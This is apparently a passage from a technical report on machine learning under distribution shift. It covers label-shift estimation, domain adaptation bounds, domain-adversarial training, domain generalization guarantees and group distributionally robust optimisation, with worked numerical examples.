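Under label shift, the weight depends only on the class, $w_y=q(y)/p(y)$, so the developer needs one number per class. But nobody has collected the labels needed to calculate $q(y)$ directly. In *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018) estimate it from the predictions of an existing classifier. They imagine a pneumonia detector trained in August, when 0.1% of patients have the disease. It flags about 0.1% of patients for months, then 5% in January.

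If pneumonia looks the same in January as in August, the classifier flags the same share of ill people and the same share of healthy people as before. Write $\hat y$ for a prediction. Then

$$q(\hat y)=\sum_y p(\hat y\mid y)\,q(y)$$

The developer can count $q(\hat y)$ on the new scans and measure $p(\hat y\mid y)$ on held-out training data, which leaves a set of linear equations for $q(y)$. Suppose the detector flags 50% of pneumonia cases and 0.05% of healthy patients. With a January prevalence of $\pi$,

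$$0.05=0.5\,\pi+0.0005\,(1-\pi)$$

so $\pi$ is about 9.9%, almost twice the share of patients flagged.

The developer can then correct the detector without retraining it by multiplying each class's predicted probability by its weight and rescaling so that the probabilities sum to one. A scan given a 5% chance of showing pneumonia in August would get an 85% chance in January. The correction is made after training, so the fading of weights in large networks doesn't affect it.

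The method needs every test class to appear in the training data. It also needs the classifier's pattern of predictions to differ between classes, so that the equations have a unique solution. The classifier can otherwise be inaccurate or overconfident, although a worse classifier requires more data. An older method, which *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019) attributes to Saerens and colleagues, uses the predicted probabilities themselves:

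1. Start with the class proportions in the training data.
2. Correct every test prediction for the current estimate of the proportions, as in the pneumonia example.
3. Average the corrected predictions to get a new estimate, and repeat until it stops changing.

*A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (2020) shows that the two methods are versions of one scheme, which estimates the class proportions by finding those that best reproduce the distribution of the classifier's outputs. The older method requires calibrated probabilities, meaning that about 70% of the cases given a probability of 70% are positive. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) reports that this method performs best in experiments when it includes a suitable calibration step.

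Both methods can be badly wrong if the shift isn't label shift. Suppose there is no outbreak, but a new X-ray machine causes the detector to flag 5% of healthy patients. The developer again sees 5% of patients flagged and calculates the same 9.9% prevalence. Lipton and colleagues suggest reweighting the training scans by the estimated class proportions and testing whether they now resemble the new scans. A clear mismatch would show that label shift is the wrong explanation, though a match wouldn't prove that it is the right one.

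### A bound on test error

Covariate shift and label shift are exact assumptions about what has stayed the same. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a bound that assumes neither. Let $\mathcal{H}$ be the set of classifiers the developer is choosing from, each with two possible answers. For every $h$ in $\mathcal{H}$,

$$R_Q(h)\;\le\;R_P(h)+\tfrac12\,d(P,Q)+\lambda$$

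$$d(P,Q)=2\sup_{h,h'\in\mathcal{H}}\Big|\Pr_P[h\ne h']-\Pr_Q[h\ne h']\Big|,\qquad \lambda=\min_{h\in\mathcal{H}}\big[R_P(h)+R_Q(h)\big]$$

The proof takes three steps. Let $h^*$ be the classifier that achieves the minimum in $\lambda$. Whenever $h$ is wrong at test, either $h^*$ is wrong too or the two disagree:

$$R_Q(h)\le R_Q(h^*)+\Pr_Q[h\ne h^*]$$

By the definition of $d$, the shift can change how often two classifiers disagree by at most half the divergence:

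$$\Pr_Q[h\ne h^*]\le \Pr_P[h\ne h^*]+\tfrac12 d(P,Q)$$

And whenever they disagree in training, at least one of them is wrong:

$$\Pr_P[h\ne h^*]\le R_P(h)+R_P(h^*)$$

Combining the three lines gives the bound, since the two errors of $h^*$ add up to $\lambda$.

Ordinary training reduces the first term, the training error. The second term, the divergence, measures how easily classifiers of this kind can separate training inputs from test inputs. The developer can estimate it by training a classifier to separate them, which requires only unlabelled data. The third term, $\lambda$, is the combined error of the best single classifier for both distributions. If it is large, no classifier in $\mathcal{H}$ does well on both, and low training error is a poor guide to test error. Measuring $\lambda$ requires test labels.

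In the cows and camels example, the rule that classifies by background has a training error of 10%. The two clues disagree 30% of the time in training and 70% at test, so half the divergence is 40 points. The best joint rule uses shape alone and errs 25% of the time on each distribution, so $\lambda$ is 50%. Adding the three terms gives a bound of 100% for the background rule, whose actual test error is 90%. The bound for the shape rule is 115%, which gives no information, and its actual test error is 25%.

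Ben-David and colleagues also used the divergence to compare sources of training data. They trained sentiment classifiers on Amazon reviews of other products, such as books and DVDs, and tested them on reviews of clothing. Test error was higher for products whose reviews were easier to distinguish from clothing reviews. For books and DVDs, the estimated divergence alone exceeded one half, so the bound on test error was no better than the error from guessing and was useful only for ranking the sources.

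### Making features look alike

The developer can control two of the bound's terms, and domain-adversarial training tries to reduce both. It uses three networks. The first converts each input into a list of numbers, called features. The second learns from the labelled training examples to predict the label from the features. The third, the discriminator, predicts from the features whether an input came from the training sample or the test sample. Each round of training adjusts the discriminator to be more accurate, and adjusts the first network to make the discriminator less accurate while keeping the label predictions accurate on training data. If this succeeds, the features have nearly the same distribution in both samples.

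But changing the features also changes $\lambda$. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives a counterexample in which each input is a single number. Training inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0, and those above −0.5 have label 1. Test inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2, and those below 1.5 have label 1. A single rule, "answer 1 between −0.5 and 1.5", labels every training and test input correctly.

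If the feature is instead the input plus 1 for training inputs and the input minus 1 for test inputs, both sets of features are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so no discriminator can separate them. But a feature value of 0.7 comes from either the training input −0.3, which has label 1, or the test input 1.7, which has label 0, and the same conflict occurs at every other value. Any classifier that uses this feature is wrong on exactly one of the two distributions at each value, so its two error rates sum to 100%. A classifier with no training errors is always wrong at test. This feature reduces the divergence to zero but raises $\lambda$ from 0 to 1.

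Matching features also causes errors whenever the class proportions differ between training and test. Suppose half the training examples are positive but only 10% of the test examples are. If the features match exactly, a classifier predicts "positive" equally often on both sets. A classifier with no training errors therefore predicts "positive" for half the test examples, so at least 40% of its test predictions are wrong. Zhao and colleagues prove a more general lower bound on the error that also covers features that match only partly. When they trained networks to transfer between collections of handwritten and photographed digits, test accuracy rose quickly and then slowly declined, even as training accuracy kept improving.

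Tachet des Combes and colleagues propose a remedy for class proportions that differ between training and test: estimate the class weights with the equations of Lipton and colleagues, and match the test features to the reweighted training features. The table shows mean test accuracy on digits and on photographs of office objects. The unbalanced versions include only 30% of the training examples from half the classes.

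| Task | No adaptation | Domain-adversarial | Domain-adversarial with class weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 77.2% | 93.2% | 94.9% |
| Digits, unbalanced | 75.7% | 83.2% | 92.5% |
| Office objects | 77.8% | 82.7% | 83.9% |
| Office objects, unbalanced | 75.7% | 76.2% | 82.6% |

Domain-adversarial training gave large gains on the balanced digits but almost none on the unbalanced office objects, where the weights restored most of the benefit. These figures somewhat overstate the adapted models' performance, because they are the best test accuracies reached at any point in training, and a developer without test labels wouldn't know when to stop. The weights wouldn't help in the counterexample with inputs between −1 and 2, because both classes are equally common in both distributions, so every weight is 1.

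### Close inputs and opposite labels

*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) shows that, in general, even a cleverer use of the unlabelled inputs can't avoid these failures. One of its examples interleaves training and test points. With 200 points in a row, numbered from 1, the odd-numbered points are the test inputs and all have label 1, while the even-numbered points are the training inputs and all have label 0. The available classifiers are thresholds, which assign 1 to points left of some cut-off and 0 to points right of it.

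Covariate shift holds, because each point has the same label in both distributions. The two input distributions are also very close. Two thresholds disagree only on the points between their cut-offs, and any such interval contains nearly equal numbers of training and test points, so half the divergence is only 1%. Each distribution also has a perfect threshold. But a threshold with no training errors must label every point from 2 onwards as 0, so it mislabels at least 99 of the 100 test points. Weighting the training points doesn't help, since all of them are labelled 0.

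$\lambda$ needs to be small, but here it is 99%. Enlarging $\mathcal{H}$ to include classifiers that can answer differently on odd and even points would reduce $\lambda$ to zero. But the larger set could also separate the training inputs from the test inputs perfectly, which would raise half the divergence to 100%, replacing one large term with another.

A small $\lambda$ isn't enough without a small divergence either. In another pair of examples, training inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, with label 1 below 0.7, 0 between 0.7 and 0.9, and 1 above 0.9. The test inputs all lie above 0.9. The two examples differ only in their test labels, which the developer doesn't see. The threshold classifier that best fits the training data switches from 1 to 0 at 0.7, so it predicts 0 on every test input. Weighted training uses only the training inputs above 0.9, so its classifier predicts 1. Weighting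 therefore reduces the test error from 100% to zero if the test labels are 1, and raises it from zero to 100% if they are 0.

In the second case the relationship between inputs and labels has changed, so covariate shift fails. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues avoid this problem by interleaving the training and test points above 0.9, so that covariate shift holds in both cases. They prove that covariate shift combined with only a small divergence or only a small $\lambda$ is not sufficient. For any learning method and any sample sizes, some labelling of the test inputs gives an error of at least 50% with probability at least one half. A small divergence and a small $\lambda$ together are sufficient, but ordinary training already works in that case.

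These are worst cases, and few real problems have labels that alternate from one point to the next. A developer who can justify assuming that similar inputs usually have the same label can rule out the interleaved points. The theorems show that assuming covariate shift alone is too weak, and that another assumption of this kind is needed.

### What labels from the test distribution add

We can use unlabelled test inputs to estimate the density ratio where the two distributions overlap, the divergence between them and, if label shift holds, the new class proportions. Sometimes we can also use them to show that an assumption is false, as in the check on label shift. We can't estimate $\lambda$ from them, because it depends on the test labels.

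A few labels can help a great deal, as with the cows and camels. In Zhao and colleagues' counterexample, one labelled test input reveals an error in a classifier that made none in training. With the interleaved points, a randomly chosen labelled test input does so at least 99% of the time. Smaller failures take more labels to detect. An error rate estimated from 100 random labelled test examples has a standard deviation of at most 5 percentage points.

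The developer can also train on the labelled test examples, but then has to choose how much weight to give them relative to a larger training set from elsewhere. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues analyse a classifier that minimises $\alpha$ times the average loss on the test examples plus $1-\alpha$ times the average loss on the others. Raising $\alpha$ reduces the harm from the mismatch, which is proportional to $(1-\alpha)\left(\tfrac12 d(P,Q)+\lambda\right)$ in their bound, but makes the weighted average loss noisier. If 100 of 1,000 labelled examples come from the test distribution and together receive half the weight, the sample is worth about 360 equally weighted examples, by the same arithmetic as for regions A and B.

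With enough labelled examples from the test distribution, adding data from other distributions does more harm than good. For a classifier and a divergence like those in the product-review experiments, minimising the bound means ignoring the original training data once there are about 3,130 labelled test examples, even if the supply of original data is infinite. That number is only illustrative, because it comes from an upper bound with simplified constants, but the reason for the switch is general. Adding original data reduces noise but not the mismatch between the distributions, so the original data stop being useful once there are enough test examples to make the noise smaller than the mismatch. This calculation considers only accuracy on the chosen test distribution, and fine-tuning on that distribution can reduce accuracy elsewhere.

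## What can be guaranteed when the test distribution is unknown

A company that trains a diagnostic tool on scans from fifty hospitals and sells it to other hospitals has no data from its future customers, so it can't reweight its training scans to match their scans or adapt the tool to each hospital. Any guarantee about the error rate at a new hospital therefore requires an assumption about how that hospital relates to the fifty.

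### Why no promise covers every domain

Suppose the fifty hospitals treat only adults and their scans all follow the same distribution, while the new hospital treats only children. Imagine two worlds that differ only in the correct labels for children's scans, so that every scan labelled diseased in one world is labelled healthy in the other, and vice versa. The training data are identical in both worlds, so the developer gets the same model. Every child the model diagnoses correctly in one world is misdiagnosed in the other, so the two error rates sum to 100% and at least one is 50% or more.

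More hospitals of the same kind wouldn't help, because fifty identical hospitals provide the same information as one large one. If a scan determines the diagnosis, each world has a classifier that is right about every adult and every child, but the developer can't tell from the training data which classifier that is. Dwork, Ghasemi and Hu (2026), in *Rural Readiness*, use identical training domains to explain why nobody can promise low error on an arbitrary unseen domain. The impossibility theorems in the previous section needed more elaborate constructions only because they covered developers who have unlabelled test inputs.

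### Domains that come from a common distribution

In ordinary learning theory, training and test examples are assumed to come from the same distribution. One can instead assume that training and test domains come from the same distribution over domains. Blanchard, Lee and Scott introduced this version of the problem in 2011 in *Generalizing from Several Related Classification Tasks to a New Unlabeled Sample*, and applied it to blood tests. A machine measures several properties of each cell in a patient's sample, and a pathologist must pick out the lymphocytes, a type of white blood cell. Each patient is a domain, because the measurements vary from patient to patient for biological and technical reasons.

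Their bound limits the gap between average training loss and expected loss on a new patient. For $N$ training patients with $n$ cells each, and a common choice of model, the gap is at most of the order of

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt N}+\sqrt{\frac{\log N}{n}}$$

The first term doesn't shrink as $n$ grows, so measuring more cells per patient can't replace recruiting more patients. In an experiment with 10 training patients and 25 test patients, their method misclassified 2.29% of cells and a single classifier trained on the pooled data misclassified 2.32%, a difference too small to favour either.

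Their classifier takes in the patient's whole unlabelled sample as well as the cell in question, so it can treat the same cell differently in different patients. Zhu, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift*, work out when information about the domain improves predictions. In the cows and camels example, if the background is 90% reliable in half of all countries and 10% reliable in the other half, it is right only half the time overall, so the best single rule uses shape and scores 75%. A rule that also takes the kind of country as input can follow the background in the first half and reverse it in the second, which scores 90%.

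Zhu and colleagues prove that this gain is at most the probability that the two rules disagree. It is at least that probability with each disagreement weighted by the informed rule's margin, which is the difference in probability between its answer and the next most likely one. Here the rules disagree on 30% of photographs, and in those cases the informed rule is right 75% of the time and the other rule is right 25% of the time. The lower limit is therefore 0.3 × 0.5, or 15 percentage points, which equals the actual gain. The information can be a description of the domain or a batch of unlabelled inputs from it. If the same classifier is best in every domain, the information brings no gain.

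### Average error, quantiles and nearly all domains

Blanchard and colleagues bound the average error over new domains, but a rule with a low average error can still fail completely on some of them. Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025) point out in *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* that a rule with an average error of 25% could be always right on three quarters of domains and always wrong on the rest. Rules A and B in the table come from another of their examples, and rule C was added for this report.

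| Rule | Error rate | Average | 90% quantile | Worst domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% on every domain | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| B | 0% on half the domains, 50% on the other half | 25% | 50% | 50% |
| C | 26% on 95% of domains, 60% on the other 5% | 27.7% | 26% | 60% |

Ordinary training on equal amounts of data from each domain picks rule B, which has the lowest average. A developer who cares only about the worst domain picks rule A. Eastwood, Robey and colleagues (2022), in *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization*, argue against both choices, because a rule with a good average may do badly on many domains and a worst-case rule guards against domains that hardly ever occur. They propose minimising a quantile of the error, meaning the smallest $t$ for which

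$$\Pr_D\big[R_D(f)\le t\big]\ge\alpha$$

where $D$ is a random domain. With $\alpha$ at 90%, this picks rule C. Setting $\alpha=1$ gives the worst case again, apart from domains of probability zero.

The developer has only the error rates on the training domains. Eastwood and colleagues fit a smooth curve to those rates, and the curve extends beyond the highest of them to allow for test domains harder than any in training. How far it extends depends on the smoothing method, so this part of the estimate is an assumption about unseen domains. Eastwood and colleagues prove that the estimated quantile approaches the true one as data accumulate. The estimated error rates become more accurate with more examples per domain, and the estimated fraction $\alpha$ with more domains. They acknowledge that a precise estimate requires many domains.

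Dwork, Hu and Shao fix an acceptable error rate $\tau$ and ask for a classifier whose error exceeds $\tau$ on at most a fraction $\gamma$ of domains.

### How many domains are enough

If a single classifier, chosen in advance, fails on more than a fraction $\gamma$ of domains, the chance that it succeeds on all of $n$ random ones is less than $(1-\gamma)^n$. Success at 59 random hospitals therefore shows with 95% confidence that the failure rate among hospitals is at most 5%. Success at five random hospitals cannot rule out a failure rate of 45% at the same confidence level, however many scans each hospital supplies.

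Training makes the problem harder, because the developer picks from many classifiers, and one of them may do well on all the training domains by luck. For examples within a single domain, the VC dimension measures how serious this problem is. A set of classifiers *shatters* some inputs if, for every way of assigning the labels 0 and 1 to those inputs, one of the classifiers produces that assignment. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of inputs they shatter. Thresholds on a line, which answer 1 to the left of a cut-off and 0 to the right, have a VC dimension of 1, because they can give a single point either label but can't label the left of two points 0 and the right one 1. The number of examples needed to learn on one distribution grows roughly in proportion to the VC dimension.

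The *domain shattering dimension* of Dwork, Hu and Shao replaces inputs with domains, and labels with success or failure. Fix the acceptable error rate $\tau$ and a margin $\eta$. The set of classifiers $\mathcal H$ shatters a set of domains $S$ if for every subset $E$ of $S$ there is a classifier $h$ in $\mathcal H$ with

$$R_D(h)<\tau-\eta\ \text{ for every } D\in E,\qquad R_D(h)>\tau\ \text{ for every } D\in S\setminus E$$

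The dimension $g$ is the size of the largest such set. If $\mathcal H$ shatters three hospitals, good results at two of them are compatible with either success or failure at the third. The dimension is at most 1 if the hospitals are so similar that any classifier with an error rate below $\tau-\eta$ at one has an error rate of at most $\tau$ at every other.

Their theorem assumes that some classifier in $\mathcal H$ has an error rate comfortably below $\tau-\eta$ on every domain, and that the developer can measure error on each training domain accurately. The developer then chooses the classifier whose highest error on any training domain is lowest. With $n$ random training domains and probability at least $1-\delta$, the fraction of new domains on which this classifier's error exceeds $\tau$ is at most of the order of

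$$\frac{g\log^2 n+\log(1/\delta)}{n}$$

The number of domains needed is roughly $g/\gamma$, ignoring logarithmic factors. No method can do much better in general, although the proof of this uses a slightly stricter error threshold and may add a few domains to the family.

The domain shattering dimension can be far smaller than the VC dimension. It is zero if all the classifiers agree wherever the domains have inputs, however much they differ elsewhere. It can also be larger, but never by more than a factor proportional to $\log(1/\eta)$. Dwork, Hu and Shao show that this factor is sometimes necessary, using thresholds on a line, which have VC dimension 1, and domains whose labels alternate along the line. The error rates of successive thresholds alternate between slightly below and slightly above 30%, and different alternation patterns produce every combination of success and failure. The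 thresholds shatter four domains with a margin of one percentage point, and seven with a margin of a tenth of a point.

So any set of classifiers with a finite VC dimension can also generalise across domains, provided that one of its members does acceptably well on all of them. But the company with fifty hospitals can't get a usable number from this result. Dwork, Hu and Shao note that the new dimension, like the VC dimension, is generally hard to compute. For large neural networks, the VC dimension is too big to give a useful upper limit.

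### Test domains as transformations of the training data

Even a developer with a single training domain may already know how domains vary. Photographs can arrive rotated or shifted, for example, without any change in what they show. Montasser, Shao and Abbe, in *Transformation-Invariant Learning and Theoretical Guarantees for OOD Generalization*, assume that every test distribution results from applying some transformation $T$, from a collection $\mathcal T$, to the training inputs while keeping the labels. The developer can then generate samples from every test distribution by transforming the training examples, and choose the classifier whose highest error under any transformation is lowest. With about

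$$\frac{\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal H\circ\mathcal T)+\log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

examples, its highest error is within $\varepsilon$ of the best that $\mathcal H$ allows. Here $\mathcal H\circ\mathcal T$ is the set of all classifiers that first transform the input and then apply a member of $\mathcal H$.

Up to constant factors, this dimension exceeds that of $\mathcal H$ by at most $\log k$ for $k$ transformations. Learning from $k$ separate hospitals requires many more scans, because each scan comes from only one hospital, whereas a developer can apply all $k$ transformations to a single scan. For linear transformations, which include rotations, shifts and masks, the dimension may not increase at all. If a model begins by multiplying its input by a matrix that can take any values, then transforming the input first just gives another matrix, so the combined classifier was already in $\mathcal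 H$. Montasser and colleagues also apply this result to convolutional networks, but those restrict the first matrix, so the argument doesn't carry over directly. For other combinations of classifiers and transformations, the increase can be large. They construct classifiers with a VC dimension of 1 for which the combined dimension is arbitrarily high.

The guarantee covers only the transformations in the collection. Making the collection very large doesn't avoid this problem. Under mild conditions some transformation turns any distribution of numerical inputs into any other, so a collection that includes everything allows every possible covariate shift. Large collections also cause trouble for worst-case training, as an example from Montasser and colleagues shows:

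| Classifier | Error under $T_1$ | Error under $T_2$ | Error under $T_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $h_1$ | 1% | 1% | 49% |
| $h_2$ | 1% | 49% | 49% |
| $h_3$ | 49% | 49% | 49% |

All three classifiers have the same worst error, so a developer who looks only at the worst case might choose $h_3$. For developers who don't know which transformations matter, Montasser and colleagues suggest maximising the number of transformations under which the error is low, which selects $h_1$. They prove that the chosen classifier has an error of at most $3\varepsilon$ under at least as many transformations as any classifier in $\mathcal H$ can handle with an error of at most $\varepsilon/3$. But a low error under two of the three transformations doesn't help much if the third is the one that occurs in practice. The developer can weight the transformations by importance if there is some basis for the weights.

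### Shifts that the training data only partly reveal

Sometimes the developer can describe the possible test distributions only in terms of quantities that the training data don't fully determine. Kostin and colleagues study this problem for linear prediction. In their model the outcome is a fixed linear function of the inputs plus noise, and domains differ because something shifts the inputs. Hidden common causes can make the noise correlate with the inputs, so a coefficient that predicts well in training may predict badly when an input shifts.

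Suppose that training hospitals differ in the brightness of their scans but never in the contrast. The differences in brightness reveal its true coefficient. For contrast, every coefficient $b$ between $-C$ and $C$ may fit the training data equally well, because correlated noise can account for the difference. Now let contrast shift at a new hospital, with a mean squared shift of at most $s^2$. If the developer's model gives contrast the coefficient $c$, the shift adds up to $(b-c)^2s^2$ to the squared error. The developer doesn't know $b$, and in the worst case the addition is

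$$(C+|c|)^2s^2$$

With $C=2$ and $s=3$, a model that ignores contrast ($c=0$) adds at most 36, and a model with $c=1$ adds up to 81.

Even the best model's worst-case error therefore grows in proportion to $s^2$, whereas along directions that did vary in training, the best achievable error levels off as the shift gets larger. Kostin and colleagues show that for large unseen shifts the best model ignores the unseen directions completely. For smaller ones it uses them in part, because they help prediction when nothing shifts.

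They tested this on measurements of gene activity in single cells, predicting each of 28 genes from three others. The training data combined undisturbed cells with cells in which one of the three predictor genes had been knocked out. When the test cells had the same gene knocked out, two methods designed to resist the kinds of shift seen in training did best. When a third or more of the test cells had a different predictor gene knocked out, those two did worse than ordinary least squares, and the method of Kostin and colleagues did best. The experiment is small and all the models are linear, but it shows that the ranking of robust methods can reverse when the test data shift in a direction not seen in training.

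### Matching the worst surviving classifier

Dwork, Ghasemi and Hu make no assumption that links the domains, and allow an adversary to choose both the training domains and the test domain. They discard every classifier in $\mathcal H$ whose error exceeds $\tau$ on any training domain, and call the remaining classifiers the benchmark set. Without further assumptions, the training data give no reason to prefer one classifier in this set to another on an unseen domain. The goal is therefore a classifier whose error on any test domain is at most $\varepsilon$ above that of the worst classifier in the benchmark set.

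Suppose that $\mathcal H$ contains only the shape rule and the background rule for cows and camels, and that $\tau$ is 30%. In a training country where the background is 90% reliable, both rules survive. If the background is only 10% reliable at test, the worst surviving rule errs 90% of the time, so the guarantee is useless. Adding a second training country, where the background is 60% reliable, eliminates the background rule. Only the shape rule then survives, and the guarantee improves to its 25% error. The strength of the guarantee therefore depends on whether the training domains rule out the bad classifiers.

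Any survivor meets the goal, so the difficulty lies in finding one from limited data. Suppose that some classifier has an error of at most $\tau-\eta$ on each of the $k$ training domains, and let $d$ be the VC dimension of $\mathcal H$. In the worst case, and up to logarithmic factors, the total number of labelled examples needed is

$$\frac{\tau}{\eta^2}\,k\,\big(d+\log(1/\delta)\big)$$

This is much more than it takes to do well on the $k$ training domains alone, where the data needed grows with $k+d$ instead of $kd$. A developer with that easier goal can combine classifiers, for instance by majority vote, but the combination may do worse on a new domain than every surviving classifier. In the hard cases behind the formula, each training domain is the only one that reveals a particular group of bad classifiers, so the learner needs a lot of data from every domain.

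The learner needs fewer examples if the benchmark set also includes classifiers that fail on a small fraction $\gamma$ of the training domains. The factor $k$ in the formula then becomes $1/\gamma$, so the number of examples no longer depends on the number of domains. The learner can pick domains at random, test all the classifiers on a small batch from each, and keep a classifier that fails on the fewest batches. With $\tau=20\%$, $\eta=10\%$, $d=100$, 95% confidence and 1,000 training domains, the strict version needs about 2 million examples, ignoring constants and logarithms. Tolerating failure on 1% of domains reduces this to about 200,000. With 50 domains, the same tolerance changes nothing, because 1% of 50 is less than one domain.

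Tolerance also weakens the guarantee because it enlarges the benchmark set, which may then include a worse member. If the background misleads in only one of 100 training countries, a tolerance of 1% still allows the background rule and so ignores the only evidence against it. Dwork, Ghasemi and Hu describe the relaxation as suitable for developers who believe that a few training domains may be anomalous.

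If the domains do come from a common distribution, every classifier in the relaxed benchmark set also does well on most new domains. The fraction of new domains on which it fails is about $\gamma$ plus a term that shrinks as the number of training domains grows. This removes the factor $k$ from the number of labelled examples that the earlier method of Dwork, Hu and Shao used, but the number of domains still has to grow with the domain shattering dimension.

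In the worst case, a small labelled sample from the test domain doesn't reduce the amount of training data needed. It starts to help only when it contains about $(d+\log(1/\delta))/\varepsilon^2$ examples, which is enough for the developer to learn from that sample alone. For $d=100$ and $\varepsilon=5\%$, that is around 40,000 examples, ignoring constant factors.

The theorem concerns problems with a very large number of remaining candidates, so it doesn't conflict with the cows and camels example. Three labelled photographs were nearly enough to pick the right rule there because the developer had only two explanations left to choose between. Small test samples also still have a use under the theorem, since a hospital can use one to estimate a finished model's error rate.

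### Which assumptions a developer can check

Some parts of the assumptions about the structure of shifts can be checked, so Eastwood and colleagues are too pessimistic about those parts when they call such assumptions often hard to justify and impossible to test. A radiologist can look at transformed scans and confirm that the diagnosis hasn't changed, and a developer can see from the training domains which measurements have varied. But nobody can confirm before deployment that the list of transformations is complete, and the limits $C$ and $s$ in the linear model have to come from knowledge of the subject.

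The assumption that one classifier does acceptably well everywhere is easy to test on the training domains, given enough labelled examples from each. If even the best available classifier errs 40% of the time at one hospital, the developer needs a different set of classifiers to choose from, or a model that uses information about the hospital. Success on every training domain is encouraging but doesn't establish that the same classifier works elsewhere.

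Developers can test the assumption of a common distribution by holding out whole domains, training on the others and measuring error on the held-out ones. Zhu and colleagues describe this as the usual way to estimate error on a new domain. It works if the available domains are a random sample of those where people will use the model, which is seldom true of hospitals. Large research centres share data more readily than rural clinics, so holding out one research centre at a time shows how the model will do at another research centre. If the data include any small clinics, holding them all out together is a more relevant test, though it gives no confidence level for clinics in general.

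The guarantee of Dwork, Ghasemi and Hu requires no assumption about the test domain, but its value depends on the worst survivor's error there, which the developer can't measure in advance. Unlabelled scans from the new hospital would narrow the range, because the developer can count how often survivors disagree without having labels. If one survivor errs on 10% of the scans and every other survivor disagrees with it on at most 4%, no survivor errs on more than 14%. The developer would still need labels to measure the 10%.

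## Training for the worst case in a set of distributions

Several guarantees in the previous section apply to the classifier whose highest error over a set of distributions is as low as possible. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) is a family of methods for training such a classifier. If $\mathcal U$ is the robustness set, which papers on DRO usually call the ambiguity set or uncertainty set, the objective is

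$$\min_f\;\sup_{D\in\mathcal U}R_D(f)$$

Ordinary training is the special case in which $\mathcal U$ contains only the training distribution. When $\mathcal U$ contains other distributions, the developer has no samples from them and has to construct them from the training data.

### How the choice of set changes the model

The simplest construction changes how often each training example occurs. *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) describes a common version, conditional value at risk (CVaR). With $n$ training examples, no example may receive more than $1/(\alpha n)$ of the total weight, so the worst-case loss is the average over the fraction $\alpha$ of examples with the highest losses. This protects any subgroup that makes up at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the data, and nobody has to specify the subgroups.

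A developer who does know the relevant subgroups can let $\mathcal U$ contain every mixture of them. The risk on a mixture is a weighted average of the risks on the groups, so it is highest when all the weight is on the worst group. The objective is then to minimise the worst group's risk.

This choice matters a lot in the cows and camels example. Suppose one group contains the animals on their usual background (90% of the training data) and the other contains the animals on the wrong background. The background rule is always right on the first group and always wrong on the second, while the shape rule is wrong 25% of the time on both.

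| Quantity to minimise | Background rule | Shape rule | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error | 10% | 25% | Background |
| Error on the worst 20% of examples | 50% | 100% | Background |
| Error on the worst group | 100% | 25% | Shape |

No value of $\alpha$ makes CVaR prefer the shape rule here. It looks for whichever examples a rule gets wrong, and the shape rule gets more of them wrong. (In practice training uses a graded loss instead of the error rate, which can change the result.)

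Like importance weighting, CVaR and group mixtures can't supply inputs that are missing from the training data. Jo, Kim and Chae (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*, give this as a reason to use a transport (or Wasserstein) distance, which measures how far examples would have to move to turn one distribution into another. A set based on this distance includes altered versions of the training photographs. To penalise a classifier for relying on the background, the set's radius must be large enough to turn pasture into sand, but a radius that large may also turn a cow into a camel. Jo and colleagues therefore measure distance between a network's learned features instead of between pixels.

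### Group DRO, step by step

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, developed the standard method for named groups, group DRO. It needs a group label for every training example but none at test. Starting from some initial weights on the groups, it repeats three steps:

1. Measure the model's loss $\ell_g$ on each group $g$.
2. Multiply each group's weight $q_g$ by $e^{\eta\ell_g}$, where $\eta$ is a step size, and rescale the weights so that they sum to one.
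3. Adjust the model to reduce the weighted loss $\sum_g q_g\ell_g$.

The table shows two rounds with $\eta=1$. The losses are invented for illustration.

| | Usual background | Unusual background |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weight | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Loss in round 1 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Weight after round 1 | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| Loss in round 2, after the model update | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Weight after round 2 | 0.21 | 0.79 |

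The second group's weight rises quickly in round 1 and more slowly in round 2, because the gap between the losses has narrowed. The weights stop changing when the losses are equal. If the first group's loss became higher, weight would move back to that group. In practice, Sagawa and colleagues estimate the losses from small batches, so training takes less than 5% longer than ordinary training.

Minimising a weighted average of group losses with fixed weights can't always find the model with the lowest worst-group loss. Suppose a developer can choose among three models whose losses on two groups are (0, 1), (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.6). The third has the lowest worst-group loss. But for any fixed weights, one of the first two has a weighted loss of at most 0.5, while the third's is 0.6, so the developer never picks the third. This is a simplified version of a counterexample from Sagawa and colleagues.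 They also prove that suitable fixed weights do exist when the loss is convex in the model's parameters, but a neural network's loss isn't.

### Waterbirds and CelebA

Sagawa and colleagues built the Waterbirds dataset by placing photographs of birds on new backgrounds. Most waterbirds appear on water and most landbirds on land, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. Their second task uses CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, and the model must tell blond hair from dark hair. Blond men are the smallest group, with 1,387 of 162,770 images. The table gives test accuracy as average / worst group.

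| Dataset and training settings | Ordinary training | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, standard | 97.3% / 60.0% | 97.4% / 76.9% |
| Waterbirds, strong penalty on large parameters | 95.7% / 21.3% | 96.6% / 84.6% |
| Waterbirds, stopping early | 93.8% / 6.7% | 93.2% / 86.0% |
| CelebA, standard | 94.8% / 41.1% | 94.7% / 41.1% |
| CelebA, strong penalty on large parameters | 95.8% / 37.8% | 93.5% / 86.7% |
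| CelebA, stopping early | 94.6% / 25.0% | 91.8% / 88.3% |

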